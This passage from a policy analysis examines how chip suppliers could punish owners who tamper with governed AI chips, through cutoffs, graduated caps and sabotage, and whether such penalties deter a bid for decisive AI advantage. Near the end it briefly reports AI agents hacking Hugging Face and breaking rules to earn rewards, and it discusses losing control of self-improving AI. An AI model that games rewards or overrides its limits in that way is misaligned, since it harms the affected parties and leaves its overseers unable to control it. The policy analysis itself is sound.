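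Parts of current export policy already work this way. An application to export H200s faces a presumption of denial unless it includes the required certification or a commitment to supply it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, under the November rule, if a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the law presumes that the chip supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt. Data centres that keep serving restricted companies without a licence after the 90-day deadline face future export restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

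Other penalties are also discretionary. For countries that tolerate evasion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says only that the Commerce Department "will consider" consequences such as import restrictions and new licence requirements. Katten recommends contracts that let data centres suspend or terminate service to customers who break the rules, but data centres can choose not to use that right. Katten also advises lenders to add export violations to the events that put a borrower in default. A lender might act sooner than a supplier because it wants its money back and has no chip sales to lose.

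Automatic penalties raise the chance of punishment. In the earlier example, suppliers had a 70% chance of acting on a finding of tampering. If a contract raised that to 95%, the overall chance of punishment would rise from 50% to 68%, and the expected loss from 59 units to 80.

Automatic penalties also punish more mistakes. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse 5% of honest owners, and suppliers using their own judgement would act on only a fifth of those accusations. An honest owner's expected loss is then about 1 unit with discretion and nearly 6 with automatic penalties. Automatic penalties still create a larger gap between a tamperer's expected loss and an honest owner's, about 75 units compared with 58. Discretion would deter better only if inspectors wrongly accused about a quarter of honest owners or more. But even a small risk of losing supply by mistake could drive honest buyers to other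 producers, so the contract should include a quick appeal.

A government can also cancel an automatic penalty it wrote itself. BIS doesn't have to give notice or invite comments before changing export rules, and the January rule took effect the day it was published. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. An act of Congress would be harder to undo, as would an agreement that let sales resume early only if every supplier government consented, much as removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote.

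## Country caps and other partial penalties

Suppliers could punish an owner without stopping all sales to it by delaying its deliveries, selling it fewer chips or selling it only older ones. Such penalties suit minor breaches and cases with doubtful evidence better than a total cutoff does, and suppliers are more likely to carry them out. The most detailed model is the American AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped most countries at about 50,000 H100s each over three years. Cutting such a cap by 25% would deny a country 12,500 chips, but only if suppliers hadn't already delivered them.

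### When the evidence is doubtful

A broken seal on a governed chip may mean that the owner tampered with it, or that a technician was careless during a repair. Suppose 5 of 100 data centres have tampered with their chips, and inspectors find broken seals at 90% of those 5 and, because of accidents, at 5% of the 95 honest ones. On average, they would find broken seals at 4.5 guilty sites and 4.75 innocent ones. Suppliers who cut off every site with a broken seal would therefore punish slightly more honest owners than tamperers.

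If inspectors checked those sites again with the same error rates, about 94% of the sites that failed twice would be guilty. The figure would be lower if a site's normal repair work kept breaking seals, because an honest site that failed once would then probably fail again. A second inspection is a small burden compared with a mistaken cutoff, and suppliers could hold back the next delivery in the meantime.

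Green and Porter (1984) analysed a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. The firms in their model form a cartel to keep output low and prices high, but each firm sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that a firm has cheated or that demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below a set level, all the firms spend a fixed time producing as much as they would without a cartel, then return to the agreement. Nobody cheats in this model, so every punishment follows an innocent fall in demand. The firms still have to punish low prices, because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

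A temporary cutoff could deter tampering in the same way, even if suppliers sometimes impose it on honest owners, but it should last no longer than necessary. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which three years without new chips cost the owner 117 units. It assumes that suppliers punish a tamperer 50% of the time and an honest owner 5% of the time.

| Length of cutoff | Tamperer's expected loss | Honest owner's expected loss |
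|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 24 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 43 | 4.3 |
| 3 years | 59 | 5.9 |

A two-year cutoff is enough to deter tampering worth 40 units, and a third year would only add to the harm from mistakes. Unlike firms in a cartel, suppliers can investigate during the cutoff and end it early if the owner turns out to be innocent.

### When the breach is small

Stigler warned against penalties that are the same for every size of offence. Under the alternative, which he called marginal deterrence, the penalty increases with the offence, so an offender always has something more to lose.

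Suppose an owner would gain 65 units by altering a few hundred chips and 100 by altering thousands, with a 50% chance of punishment in both cases. If any breach brings a three-year cutoff, the expected loss is about 59 units either way. The owner chooses the large breach because it comes out 41 units ahead, compared with 6 for the small one. If suppliers instead impose a penalty of 40 units for the small breach, the expected loss from that breach falls to 20 units. The owner then comes out 45 units ahead with the small breach, so it has a reason not to alter more chips.

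An owner that values the small breach at only 30 units would tamper under the lighter penalty, but would have complied under the threat of a full cutoff if it believed that threat. If suppliers would cut off supply for a small breach only 10% of the time, the expected loss is 12 units, less than the 20 from a lighter penalty that they impose half the time.

Ostrom (1990) found a similar pattern in *Governing the Commons*, a study of communities that share pastures, forests and irrigation systems. The arrangements that lasted usually had graduated sanctions, which start small and increase when offences are more serious or repeated. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught a rule-breaker on the common land might demand a little cash or saké, while the worst offenders risked banishment. Ostrom argued that a small penalty reminds people that others are watching, whereas a heavy one for a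 single lapse can cause resentment. Villagers can watch each other fairly easily, but a state might admit to a minor breach to hide a serious one, so suppliers need a thorough inspection before they treat any breach as minor.

Belfield's domestic scheme also allows for graduated penalties. The sanctions for an unauthorised training run would depend on how culpable the developer and data centre were.

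### Steps short of a cutoff

The table lists six responses, from mildest to most severe, with one plausible way to end each of them.

| Response | What the owner loses | How soon | How normal supply resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections | Staff time, privacy and some running time | Within days | The site passes a set number of inspections |
| Delayed deliveries | Use of the new chips during the delay | At the next delivery | The site passes, and suppliers release the chips |
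| Lower quantity cap | Part of its future supply | Within months, or later if it has bought ahead | Suppliers raise the cap in stages after clean inspections |
| Older chips only | Speed and energy efficiency | At the next order | Suppliers allow newer models after repairs and clean inspections |
| Smaller clusters | Use of new chips in large training runs | When it installs the next chips | Inspectors approve larger clusters |
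| Full denial | All future supply | At the next delivery, with losses growing every year | The owner repairs or surrenders altered chips and readmits inspectors |

If an owner can buy only older chips, its loss depends on whether suppliers also limit how many it can buy. Nvidia's average chip in 2026 has about 3.9 times the computing power of the older H200. An owner that gets one H200 in place of each new chip loses about 74% of the computing power it would have added. If it can buy four H200s in place of each new chip, it loses none, but it needs much more space and electricity.

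Selling older chips to an offender can also hurt other customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that if memory is scarce, making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, because both use the same kind of memory.

Limits on cluster size would affect training much more than ordinary use. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress suggests selling chips in fixed sets and slowing their connections to chips outside the set. If each set held 1,000 H100s, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take one set about 40 years. The owner could still use any number of sets to run finished models for its customers. The limit wouldn't affect chips the owner already had, though, and the owner might find ways to train across several sets.

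Suppliers also have to decide whether the owner gets the withheld chips later or never. If they deliver them all as soon as the site passes inspection, the owner has lost only time. But in a shortage like the one in 2026, other customers would probably take the chips, and the owner would go to the back of the queue.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule divided the world into three groups, as its text shows in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy in an archive of AI laws:

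- The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, had no country cap.
- China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo faced a presumption of denial.
- All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, had a cap for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences up to the cap and refuse them after that.

BIS set the cap at 790 million units of total processing performance, the measure it later used in its remote-access rule. An H100 counts as 15,832 units, so the cap equals 49,899 H100s. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives 15,840 units for the H200, which would make the cap 49,874 H200s. Both round to the usual figure of 50,000.

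The cap covered all three years, which averages about 16,600 H100s a year. Newer chips would have used it up faster. At the average performance of Nvidia's 2026 output, the whole cap would have allowed only about 12,800 chips. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count towards it. Neither did weaker models such as the H20, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country could get its cap raised by up to 100% if its government gave the United States assurances, but Rhodium Group found no way for it to join the top group.

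Approved companies had their own limits, and their chips didn't count towards the country's cap. A "national" approval let a company build up chips in one country on a quarterly schedule. The table converts the rule's main limits into H100s.

| Limit | Processing units | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with full increase | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
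| National approval, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National approval, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| National approval, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |
| Small-purchase exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |

Companies based in the top group could apply for a "universal" approval, which let them put up to 25% of their AI computing power in countries outside the group, but no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of that power in the United States. A cloud company with a million H100s could put 70,000 in a single capped country, more than that country's cap. In Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said the country caps were meant to push companies into seeking approval, which would show American authorities who was using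 the chips.

The approval system came close to a supply penalty for tampering. Approved companies had to install hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering, report their chips twice a year and cooperate with audits. If a company broke the terms, BIS could withdraw its approval in one country or worldwide, and could deny it chip allocations or export licences. In 2027, a company that lost its national approval would have gone from its own limit of 320,000 H100s to sharing a national limit of 50,000 with every other unapproved buyer in the country.

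Nobody found out how well this would work. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies didn't have to comply with most of it until 15 May, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). In May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

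### Limits in late 2026

The United States had no general system of country caps in early December 2026. The nearest equivalent was the reported allowance of 100,000 chips a year for G42 and Oracle in the Emirates, which came from a separate agreement.

American officials considered a replacement that set conditions according to the size of a purchase. The leaked draft put purchases of fewer than 1,000 Nvidia GB300s in the lowest tier, according to Fudan University. Republic World (2026) reports that foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments, and that purchases of 200,000 or more might have required investment in American data centres or security guarantees. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Suppliers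 could adapt the idea by making an offender meet a higher tier's conditions to buy even a small number of chips.

The November rule on remote access doesn't cap any country's total, but it has a procedure for adding to the list of countries that need licences, according to National Law Review. BIS could use this procedure as a flexible penalty, since it could then delay, reduce or refuse shipments to a country one application at a time.

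Burga proposed that BIS cut the small-purchase exception from 1,700 to 200 H100s a year in countries with a high risk of smuggling. Buyers there could still get 1,700 if the chips had certified security features that were tamper-resistant or tamper-evident. BIS could withdraw a model's certificate if its protection proved inadequate, so a chipmaker whose chips were easy to tamper with would lose sales. BIS abolished the exception along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, so the proposal would now need a different legal basis.

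The January 2026 rule on H200-class sales to China sets another kind of limit, tied to US shipments. For each product, the exporter must certify that the total processing performance it ships to China and Macau is less than 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). American customers therefore get at least two of every three chips that the exporter ships to these destinations combined.

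*Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* puts the limit at about 900,000 H200s, which implies that American customers had received about 1.8 million. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by January, so the limit would have covered less than half of those orders. The limit can grow only if Americans buy more H200s, and they will presumably buy fewer as they switch to newer chips.

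The H200 limit applies regardless of what the buyers do, so it isn't a penalty. BIS could make it one by lowering the percentage after a breach. Reducing it from 50% to 25% would lower the limit to 450,000 chips. In late 2026 that would have had little or no effect on China, because Beijing was keeping most H200s out and Nvidia had stopped shipping them.

### A ladder for a country capped at 50,000 chips

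Suppose a country has a cap of 50,000 H100s and has already received 20,000. It expects the other 30,000 over two years, in deliveries of 7,500 every six months. The table lists penalties for increasingly serious breaches.

| What inspectors find | Response | Chips withheld for good | Final stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few broken seals | Extra inspections | None | 50,000 |
| More broken seals that the owner can't explain | Next delivery six months late | None | 50,000 |
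| Deliberate tampering with a few chips | Cap cut by 25% | 12,500 | 37,500 |
| Tampering with thousands of chips, or a second offence | Cap cut by 50% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Refusal to admit inspectors | Full denial | 30,000 | 20,000 |

The 25% cut may take a long time to have any effect. The country can still receive 17,500 chips, so if suppliers keep to the old schedule, the next two deliveries will arrive in full and the country won't run short for 18 months. To make the penalty work sooner, suppliers should withhold all of the next delivery and 5,000 chips from the one after. They could restore half of the 12,500 withheld chips after six months of clean inspections and the rest after a year.

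Cutting a country's current cap also has less effect if the breach comes after most of the chips have arrived. If the country had already received 40,000 of its 50,000 chips, a 25% cut, a 50% cut and full denial would all withhold the same 10,000. The penalty would then give a country that had committed a minor breach no further reason to avoid a major one. To prevent this, suppliers would have to reduce the country's next cap too, and tell it in advance how large that cap would be. BIS set no country caps beyond 2027, according to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

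### Buying early or buying elsewhere

A multi-year cap encourages a country to buy as early as possible. If it buys all 50,000 chips in the first year, suppliers have nothing left to withhold in the next two. A quarterly schedule, like the one for companies with national approval, would prevent this.

Buyers may also rush to reserve a share of the cap. Lin and Harithas of CSIS expected companies to apply for licences before finalising their purchases, to secure a place. BIS required a purchase order with each application and would generally have limited licences to one year, so unused reservations would have expired. But buyers could have filled a year's quota with orders they might later reduce, and BIS might not have had an accurate record of how much of the quota remained.

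A company that can't get enough chips in one country can build a data centre in another and use it remotely. The Diffusion Rule made this hard for Chinese companies because it classified a company by the country of its ultimate parent (SemiAnalysis, *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, 2025). But BIS counted chips by destination, so a company from one capped country could probably have used another country's unfilled quota. To stop an offender from doing this, suppliers would need to limit its purchases worldwide. Smuggling between countries would weaken the cap further.

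Smugglers could also exploit exceptions for small buyers. Burga warns that they can set up a shell company within hours or days for a few thousand dollars. If each company could buy 1,700 H100s, eight could replace the 12,500 chips lost to a 25% cut within a year. Under Burga's limit of 200, smugglers would need 63 companies, which would be harder to hide.

### Innocent users and penalties treated as fees

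A lower country cap also hurts people who had nothing to do with the tampering. If the offending company had placed a fifth of the country's orders, and suppliers spread the 12,500-chip reduction in proportion to orders, the offender would lose 2,500 chips and the other buyers would lose 10,000 in total. Suppliers should therefore reduce the company's own allocation where they can, and cut the country's cap only if its government ordered or protected the tampering.

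Keeping the exception for small purchases would protect many innocent users. American officials said most chip orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations, were below the 1,700-chip limit, according to Khaleej Times. Suppliers have to weigh this against the risk that shell companies could use the exception.

Caps can also drive customers away. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that the rule would hurt economies such as Malaysia and India and might encourage capped countries to adopt Chinese open-source AI. A cap that suppliers lower only after proven tampering should drive fewer customers away.

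Owners may also accept a small penalty in exchange for tampering. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have decided that they were paying for extra care. A chip owner that expects a modest, predictable cut in its chip supply might reason the same way.

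If each chip is worth $30,000 more to the country than it costs, losing 12,500 chips costs the country $375 million. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected cost is about $188 million, which a wealthy government could easily accept for a military project. Suppliers could increase the penalty for every further breach and stop all deliveries until the owner has repaired or surrendered the altered chips, so that the owner can't accept one penalty and go on tampering. But a partial penalty won't deter the owner if a model it trained in the meantime is worth more than the chips it loses.

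## When the prize is a decisive AI advantage

A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough that rivals can no longer effectively resist or punish its holder. An owner that hopes to win one by tampering with its chips has little reason to fear a supply cutoff. The gain could be enormous, the penalty takes years to have its full effect, and a winner might be able to ignore it or force suppliers to sell again. A cutoff can still deter a bid that would take several years, because the owner would need many more chips to complete it. It would do little to deter a bid that took six months. Estimates from 2026 suggest that AI doesn't yet speed up its own development enough to make such a short bid promising. But these estimates are very rough, and some plausible changes to them would reverse that conclusion.

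### A gain larger than any cutoff

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of advantage that a state might get from AI. With "subnuclear dominance", it could overpower its rivals without upsetting nuclear deterrence, perhaps by using a cyberweapon to destroy their critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat their nuclear forces, for example by finding their missile submarines or shooting down all their missiles.

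A cutoff can't take away anything as valuable as a decisive AI advantage. In the earlier worked example, the owner buys 100 units of computing power a year and would lose 400 units under a permanent cutoff with no substitutes or leakage. With a 50% chance of punishment, the expected loss is 200 units. Suppose the owner values a decisive advantage at 10,000 units and would escape the penalty if it won. It would tamper if it thought its chance of winning was above about 2%. Even if punishment were certain, that threshold would rise only to about 4%.

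The assumption that a winner escapes the penalty is reasonable. A state with a strategic monopoly could threaten Taiwan or the Netherlands until their companies resumed sales. A state with a smaller lead might offer other countries access to its AI in exchange for chips.

### The last-round problem

The threat of a cutoff depends on future business, so it fails if both sides know which deal will be the last. Suppose two parties know they will deal with each other exactly ten times. In the tenth round, neither has later business to lose, so both cheat if they gain by it. Both can foresee this, so cooperating in the ninth round won't secure cooperation in the tenth, and they cheat in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so they never cooperate.

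In most trading relationships, the threat of losing future deals can deter cheating because nobody knows which deal will be the last. But a chip owner seeking a decisive AI advantage can choose its last deal by waiting to tamper until it thinks it has enough chips.

The prospect of a last round also weakens the threat in earlier rounds. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 25% chance each year that it or a rival will gain a decisive advantage and make later chip sales irrelevant. Its discount factor then falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and its loss from a permanent cutoff falls from 400 units to 150.

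Suppliers may anticipate an owner's bid for a decisive AI advantage and stop selling before it has enough chips to make the attempt. That would prevent some bids, but an owner that expected the cutoff might act sooner.

### Aarne and Petrie's model

In an appendix to their 2025 report, Aarne and Petrie model two rival states or blocs that have agreed to limit AI development. Each can keep the agreement or defect, which means secretly breaking it to get ahead. Once the other side discovers this, it abandons the agreement too, and both race without restrictions. Neither side gains by defecting as long as

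U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

The terms are:

- U(W) is the value of winning the race, on a scale where keeping the agreement is worth 1.
- P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect wins the race, provided there is no catastrophe.

A lost race and a catastrophe are each worth 0, so the left side of the inequality is a state's expected payoff from defecting, and the right side is its payoff from keeping the agreement.

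If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, winning is worth 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, after allowing for the risk of catastrophe. Cooperation holds if the defector's chance of winning is below 1 ÷ 1.35, or 0.74. If U(W) is 2, the limit falls to 0.56. The table gives the limit for other values.

| Value of winning | 5% risk of catastrophe | 10% risk | 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
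| 5 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cared mainly about keeping what it had would put the value near 1, while one that wanted twice as much territory and resources twice as badly would put it between 2 and 10. At 5, even a state with a one-in-four chance of winning would defect, unless it thought the risk of catastrophe was well above 10%.

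If a catastrophe is likely enough, a state is better off not defecting, even if it is sure to win. Setting P(W|D) to 1 in the inequality shows that this happens when P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), which is 33% if winning is worth 1.5 and 80% if it is worth 5. Aarne and Petrie's report gives the threshold as 1/U(W), which would be 67% and 20%. This must be a mistake, because 1/U(W) falls as the prize becomes more valuable, and it would take a larger risk to deter a state from a more valuable prize. The mistake doesn't affect the limits of 0.74 and 0.56.

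Since losing is worth zero, suppliers can't make it worse by withholding chips from the loser. As a penalty, a cutoff matters in this model only if it lowers the defector's chance of winning. Take a state that values winning at 2, sees a 10% risk of catastrophe and thinks it has a 65% chance of winning. Defecting is worth 1.17 to it. If the threat of a cutoff lowers its chance to 50%, defecting is worth 0.9 and the state keeps the agreement. If its chance falls only to 60%, defecting is worth 1.08 and the state still defects.

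Aarne and Petrie admit that scoring losing as zero is unrealistic, because a state would probably rather lose to another state than be destroyed by AI. If losing is worth 0.3, the limit for a state that values winning at 2 falls from 0.56 to 0.48, so an even chance of winning is enough to make it defect. A cutoff could then make losing worse, but reducing its value to 0.2 would raise the limit only to 0.51.

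Chip sales may be more useful as a reward. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the trailing state could offer the leading state concessions to join an agreement. If a reliable supply of chips raised the value of keeping the agreement from 1 to 1.2, the limit for a state that values winning at 2 would rise from 0.56 to 0.67.

### Six months or three years

The effect of a cutoff on the chance of winning depends mainly on how long the bid takes. The table assumes that without a cutoff, the owner's chip stock would have grown 2.6-fold a year, in line with the world total, and that 2% of its chips fail each year.

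| | Six-month bid | Three-year bid |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power during the bid, with a cutoff on the first day | 78% of plan | 17% of plan |
| The same, with a cutoff after three months | 93% of plan | 21% of plan |
| Share of world computing power at the end, with a cutoff on the first day | 61% of original share | 5.4% of original share |
| The same, with a cutoff after three months | 78% of original share | 6.8% of original share |

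A three-month delay between tampering and the supply cutoff is realistic if inspectors visit infrequently and suppliers need time to act on what they find. A chip owner making a six-month bid for a decisive AI advantage would then lose only 7% of the computing power it had planned to use.

A crude example shows how a cutoff could change the chance of winning. Suppose the defector and its rival have equal chip stocks, but a head start makes the defector's computing power count double. Suppose also that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined computing power. Without a cutoff, the defector has a 67% chance. With a cutoff after three months, it has a 65% chance in a six-month bid and a 30% chance in a three-year bid. If it values winning at 2 and sees a 10% risk of catastrophe, it needs a chance above 56% to make a bid worthwhile, so the cutoff deters only the three-year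 bid.

### Whether AI can speed up its own development

To win in six months with a frozen stock of chips, an owner would need its AI to improve very quickly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) study almost exactly this case in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as researchers and training chips. Better AI finds better algorithms, which produce better AI, and progress accelerates only if each round adds more than the one before.

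In their simplest calculation, the acceleration sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1. The first is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. They set it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The second is the gain in AI's abilities from better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The third is the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and there is almost no direct evidence for it. It has to be more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

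Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% a point. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic's engineers went from getting no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% a point. Reaching the threshold would take a roughly ten-fold gain over the same 16 points.

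The four-fold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them. The engineers were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But the average could hide a recent increase. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9%, while the latest points would be above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. With the six-fold estimate described earlier, it falls to about 9%, and with a ten-fold estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, to 7%. The loop would then already be strong enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown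 100-fold in six months.

Two of the paper's co-authors call the calculation very loose in a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do. They think there are good reasons why an acceleration might fade, but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

Other evidence is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. But in August 2025, superforecasters gave only an 8% chance, and experts a 20% chance, that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029.

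AI agents have found it harder to improve work that people have already refined. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Earlier contestants had made training 33 times as fast through 82 improvements, and each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work, worth around $2,500. METR gave the AI models up to $10,000 of computing, which is about what people would be paid for four of those 1% gains. According to The Decoder, the models made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares research agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. An owner secretly seeking a decisive AI advantage could make quick gains at first and then slow down.

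A shortage of chips could also end the acceleration early. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. An owner who can't get more chips could have thousands of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

New algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In their extreme case, ability is *T* × min(*A*, *T*), where *T* is training computing power and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 4 to 10 increases ability from 40 to 100, but raising *A* further adds nothing until the owner gets more chips. If progress works like this, a cutoff would do much more to stop a decisive bid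 than the three-fold or six-fold estimates suggest.

### What stands between a lead and victory

A state could build the best AI and still fail to gain a decisive advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligent AI. Others they cite expect spies to steal any breakthrough before its owner can benefit much. New weapons must also be designed, tested and produced. These obstacles make success less likely, but deterrence depends on what the owner believes about its chances. Rendall and colleagues point out that rivals may reach very different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

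Using a powerful AI widely may take more chips than training it did. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend on both how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run it. This should make a cutoff more effective, because the winner of the training race would still need new chips. But the chips that trained a model can also run it. An owner with 100,000 H100s has 12,500 servers, and can run 6,250 copies of the model at once if each copy takes two servers. That could be enough for a devastating cyberattack, but probably not to run a large economy or mass-produce a missile defence. A cutoff is therefore less of an obstacle to gaining a decisive advantage through a cyberattack than through the other two routes.

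Rivals also won't wait for the defector to gain a decisive advantage. Aarne and Petrie expect agreements that only verify what chips do to be more stable in this respect than ones in which the chips enforce the rules. With verification alone, the other side can start using its own chips in forbidden ways as soon as it discovers the cheating, which keeps the defector's chance of winning near 50%. If the chips enforce the rules, a state that has secretly learned to remove the restrictions may get far ahead while its rival is still trying to remove them.

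Aarne and Petrie think that near-real-time checks might leave a defector only hours to win, and they don't find a win that fast very plausible at present. But inspections of tamper-evident chips are much slower. If winning takes six months and the next inspection is three months away, the defector may have the first three months to itself. Once the rival responds, both sides are in an unrestricted race, with all its risks.

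One of those risks is that the defector loses control of its own AI. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. If the risk were 25%, a state that values winning at 2 would defect only if it had at least a 67% chance of winning, compared with 56% if the risk were 10%.

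Events in 2026 have made this fear more concrete. Rendall and colleagues cite the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to earn rewards. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also accepts that systems able to build their own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. A secret bid that relied on AI-led research would be rushed and would run this risk.

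Fear of losing control of the AI may still not restrain the state that matters most. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, though a leader who did so would also have less reason to pursue it. The dangerous case is a leader who believes AI can bring a decisive advantage and thinks it will be easy to control. A state with a long lead could also use some of that time to make its AI safer, a possibility that Aarne and Petrie acknowledge their model leaves out.

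### Threatening sabotage

Rivals could attack the project instead of waiting for its owner's chips to fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues call their version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bids for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might start with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run and, if those fail, bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading AI powers are already in this situation.

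Unlike a cutoff, sabotage affects the chips the owner already has, and it can work within days. It can also deter defection even if it might fail. The state in the earlier example values winning at 2, sees a 10% risk of catastrophe and has a 65% chance of winning. A 15% chance that sabotage would stop its bid is enough to make defecting a bad choice. If the state values winning at 5, sabotage needs about a 66% chance of success.

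It is unclear whether sabotage would work that often. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the threat can be stable only if each side can see and disrupt what the other is doing. Governed chips and inspections could provide some of that visibility, even if suppliers never imposed a cutoff. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough, and a state that expected such attacks could copy its models and spread its chips among several sites.

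The main danger is war. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless, but think one might take the risk if its rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. A mistake would also be much more serious than in a supply dispute, because a supplier that misreads a broken seal can resume deliveries, while a government that bombs a data centre by mistake may have started a war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest reducing the danger by agreeing in advance how each side would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

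In Aarne and Petrie's model, the risk of war would help deter defection because it raises P(doom). But everyone else would face that risk too. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say they can't determine whether nuclear conflict is more likely under mutual threats of sabotage or in an open race. They also worry that states might build AI systems to police and undermine their rivals, which could make those systems more dangerous to people generally.

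Besides export controls and sanctions, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have a coalition led by the United States and China disrupt a forbidden project if necessary. The threat of disruption would be powerful against a third country, which would face both superpowers, but much weaker against either of the two leaders, since only the other would be strong enough to carry it out.

A supply cutoff is less likely than sabotage to start a war, but it could still start one. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with strong armed forces that is falling behind in AI may feel pressure to use its military strength while that strength still matters. Cutting off such a state's chips would make it fall behind faster. If that state were China, it would be just across the Taiwan Strait from the factories that make most of the world's best chips.
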